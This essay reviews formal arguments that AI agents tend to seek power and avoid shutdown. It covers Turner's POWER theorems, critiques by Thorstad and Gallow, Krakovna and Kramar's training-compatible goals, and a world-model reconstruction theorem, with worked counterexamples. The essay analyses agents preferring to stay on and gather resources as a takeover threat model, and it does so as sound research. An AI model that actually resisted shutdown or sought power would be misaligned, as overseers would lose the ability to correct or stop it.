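Both columns are correct, and the theorem holds in both. If the log never ends and the agent always has two buttons, an infinite tree of the same shape follows every state. With independent uniform rewards, POWER is then the same in every state, whether the agent is on or off. It is 2/3 for a very impatient agent and about 0.82 for a very patient one.

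Turner agreed that most goals defined over the logged states give no reason to avoid shutdown. But those goals include ones that reward an agent for which dead button it pressed after it was off, and the goals people might give an agent are more structured. If you carry the original rewards over to the logged version, the goals ignore the log, so both "off" endings get the same reward and turning off is again best in 2 of 6 orders.

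The critic replied that nobody has to add the log, because if the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, a complete description of the present already determines the past. Turner had pointed out that a security camera stops recording an agent's choices once the agent is destroyed, whereas the imagined log continues. The critic answered with the example of a robot shut in a box. The robot can still make choices that leave traces inside the box, but it can't affect anything outside.

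They agreed that the distribution over goals matters, and both suggested giving simpler goals more weight. Neither calculated POWER for such a distribution, so they left open whether it would favour avoiding shutdown.

### Counting goals

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a similar point by modelling shutdown differently. In the "Dreamland Problem", shutdown is a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If a six-state Dreamland replaces the "off" state in the unlogged example, entering it is optimal for a very patient agent in three quarters of the reward orders, compared with one third for the single "off" state.

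Thorstad argues that this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive options. They can say that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, but then counting states no longer predicts behaviour. Or they can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make agents harmless.

Turner's reply about the log amounts to taking the first option. This preserves the shutdown-avoidance result in the small example, but the same reasoning applies to the states outside Dreamland. If the agent is also indifferent between rooms A and B, they count as one outcome, and turning off is best half the time.

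Thorstad also asks why anyone should care about most shuffles of a reward function. An agent with a particular reward function doesn't act on the shuffled versions. The number of shuffles matters only if designers could easily have produced one by mistake, and Thorstad thinks that needs a separate argument. Someone who meets an old lady might help, insult, mug or murder her. If the four actions have different moral values, helping is best in only 6 of the 24 ways to shuffle those values, but this is no reason to expect a fairly decent person to attack her.

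An earlier model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares depends on design in the same way. Their agent can destroy a useful bit in one region of a toy universe to create one in another. If it values a bit in the human region at 1 and a bit elsewhere at 3, it gains 2 from each transfer out of the human region. With the values swapped, it moves resources into the human region instead. Thorstad points out that the designers set these values.

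Thorstad also objects, more broadly, that the theorems don't establish what arguments about catastrophe need. Keeping options open, or being well placed to achieve your goals, falls far short of permanently disempowering humanity. An agent that values shutdown most could even count as seeking power by shutting itself down.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner has since criticised how the original paper applies to AI, arguing that it relies heavily on the mistaken idea that a trained agent tries to obtain reward. Reward changes the agent's behaviour during training, but the resulting agent need not pursue reward at all. Turner now considers the focus on optimal policies misleading for alignment and has added disclaimers to the paper.

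Turner thinks the 2022 sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, is more likely to apply to realistic agents. It drops the requirement that agents be optimal and requires only that changing some parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect what they do. The results cover agents that sample a few plans at random and choose the best. Turner still likes the theorems in both papers and hasn't withdrawn any of them.

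In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to take training into account. They consider every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and call these the training-compatible goals. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour. The two goals require different actions if someone moves the coin.

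Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state where it can shut down or go on to other new states. Suppose it can reach n states that it can keep returning to. For each compatible goal that favours shutdown, swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of each of those states in turn gives n different goals that favour staying on. They conclude that at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, or three quarters if n is 3.

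They list the assumptions they would like future work to relax. Two of these are that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible ones. The others are that there are finitely many states and actions, rewards aren't negative, the discount factor is high, and the agent can't get back from the new state to any state it visited in training.

The ban on negative rewards matters because the agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once. Suppose shutdown and two rooms have rewards of −1, −2 and −3 in some order, and γ is 0.9. Shutting down gives a total discounted reward of at least −3, while staying in a room forever gives at most −10, so shutdown is best in all six orders.

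The theorem also needs an assumption that isn't on the list. Suppose the agent spent its training in one room and never used the one-way door out of it. Behind the door is a new state, from which the agent can shut down or enter a second room and stay there. At γ = 0.9, consider the 24 ways to give these four states rewards of 100, 20, 1 and 0:

- Staying in the training room gives the most total discounted reward in 10 of the 24, so those 10 are training-compatible.
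- In the new state, shutting down is best for 6 of the 10 and entering the second room is best for 4.

Here n is 1, so at least half of the compatible goals should favour avoiding shutdown. The proof fails because a swap can move a large reward into the second room, and an agent with that goal would have used the door during training. Requiring that no action in a training state can lead to a new state fixes the proof.

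Enumeration can find a missing assumption like this one, but it can't show that training picks goals at random. Training might favour simple goals, or goals close to what the designers intended, and the n/(n + 1) figure wouldn't apply in either case.

### Valuing power and pursuing it

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes the claim that power would be useful to an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but trying to become one would take time and probably fail. An agent that only wants to bring you milk as soon as possible has no reason to delay by gathering resources.

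Gallow imagines a superintelligence with random desires, where how much it values one possible world is independent of how much it values another. Gallow then asks whether, given n choices, any particular kind of choice has a better than 1/n chance of being rational. Gallow finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve the agent's current desires, and choices that leave more choices open later, but no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. Gallow concludes that these results give at best weak support for expecting catastrophe.

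One critic objected that comparing individual plans can hide a tendency. Suppose the agent can develop a technology and then choose among nine projects, or skip the technology and do a tenth. With random desires, in any pair of the ten plans, each is equally likely to be the better one, but the best plan overall starts with the technology nine times out of ten. The bias towards leaving choices open that Gallow describes covers this case, so the disagreement is about how often technology or resources open up choices.

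Another critic objected that a real agent would value similar worlds similarly. This could weaken the tendency in the technology example. If the agent values all nine projects equally, the chance that the technology comes first falls from nine tenths to one half. Gallow responded, fairly, that critics should specify which distribution over desires they would use instead. The argument about action logs also stopped at the question of which distribution to use.

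Later papers disagree about how much of the argument holds. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals, which challenges one of Gallow's biases. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that power is a convergent goal, but that this has limited predictive value because often no option clearly gives an agent more power than the others. It should be more predictive when an agent has a chance at near-absolute power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that wanting power doesn't imply wanting to destroy everyone else, and compare AI systems to states that seek power without destroying their rivals.

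### Are the gridworld results experimental evidence?

Harris and simonsdsuo describe their gridworld results as "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis". Their main finding was that agents with unrelated goals tend to value states in opposing ways.

The results are direct evidence about POWER in those gridworlds. Harris and simonsdsuo didn't know in advance what correlations the program would produce, so the calculation was informative. But the program computes optimal policies for random reward functions, and its output follows entirely from the environment, the rewards and the definition of POWER. It doesn't test whether an AI system trained for some task tries to gain power.

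POWER also may not match the ordinary meaning of "power". A reader of the gridworld posts gave the example of a car buyer who makes a binding public commitment to pay no more than $5,000. If the seller would accept that price, the commitment improves the buyer's bargaining position by removing options. The same reader pointed out that a machine built only to make paperclips might be bad at every other task. Averaging over many possible goals would give it little POWER, even if nobody could stop it from making paperclips.

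### A test on agents that break the assumptions

Some researchers have tested a theorem's conclusion on agents that don't meet its assumptions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, anyone can reconstruct its environment from its choices.

Their environment is an MDP without rewards, with finitely many states. The agent sees the full state, can get from any state to any other, and chooses its actions without randomness. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

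√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The reconstruction offers the agent a choice between two goals. For example, the agent can press button a and then try to reach a certain state at most k times in 100 attempts, or press b and try to reach it more than k times. If the true probability per attempt is 0.3, the chance of at most 29 successes is 46% and the chance of at most 30 is 55%. A perfect agent therefore switches from b to a at k = 30, and the algorithm estimates the probability as (30 − ½)/100 = 0.295.

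A quick check shows the printed bound is slightly too strong for this estimate. If the state is impossible to reach, P and the bound are both zero, but the half in the formula still makes the estimate wrong by 1/(2n) for n attempts. A later version of the theorem has an extra 1/n in its bound, which is enough to cover this error.

For the experiment, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most 5 possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with 10 agents for each amount. A simpler version of the algorithm then reconstructed the environment from each agent's choices. These are the mean errors in the reconstructed probabilities:

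| Steps of experience | Goals of depth 10 | Goals of depth 50 | Goals of depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, however much experience they had. This makes δ equal to 1, so the theorem's bound is infinite and guarantees nothing. The reconstruction was still fairly accurate because the agents did well on average. A numerical check couldn't have shown this, since it would have used only agents that met the theorem's assumption.

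But Richens and colleagues had built a world model into these agents. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used those estimates to choose between goals. The algorithm takes only the choices as input and infers the estimates that would produce them.

The errors are about what you'd expect from the agents' own limited data. With 10,000 random steps, each of the 100 combinations of state and action gets about 100 trials. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives an average error of about 0.03. Goals deeper than 50 barely reduce the errors further, presumably because by depth 50 the algorithm has recovered nearly everything in the agent's model.

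The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a model from an imperfect agent that has one. It doesn't test the more surprising claim that capable agents trained without an explicit model must learn one anyway. To test that, you'd have to train such an agent on many goals and try to reconstruct its environment, in a setup where the reconstruction could really fail. One small random environment also gives little idea of how the method would work on a language model or a robot.

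Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act randomly or can't see the full state. For agents that act randomly, δ must be below one half. Otherwise an agent could flip a coin to choose between the two goals, then pursue the chosen one perfectly. It would succeed half the time, which is at least half the best possible chance, and its choice would reveal nothing about the environment. The extension brings the assumptions closer to real systems, but it is a proof and doesn't test trained agents.

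Other researchers already apply the original result more widely. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a model that simulates environments for language-model agents, cites the result as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. But "world model" has several meanings, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes video generators and learned simulators among them. In the theorem, a world model is a table of approximate transition probabilities that someone could work out from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses such a table to plan.

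The table can also be accurate on average but miss rare events. If an action causes an accident once in 1,000 attempts, the theorem allows an error of about 0.0018 even for a perfect agent and goals of depth 600, so the reconstructed model could put the chance of an accident at zero.
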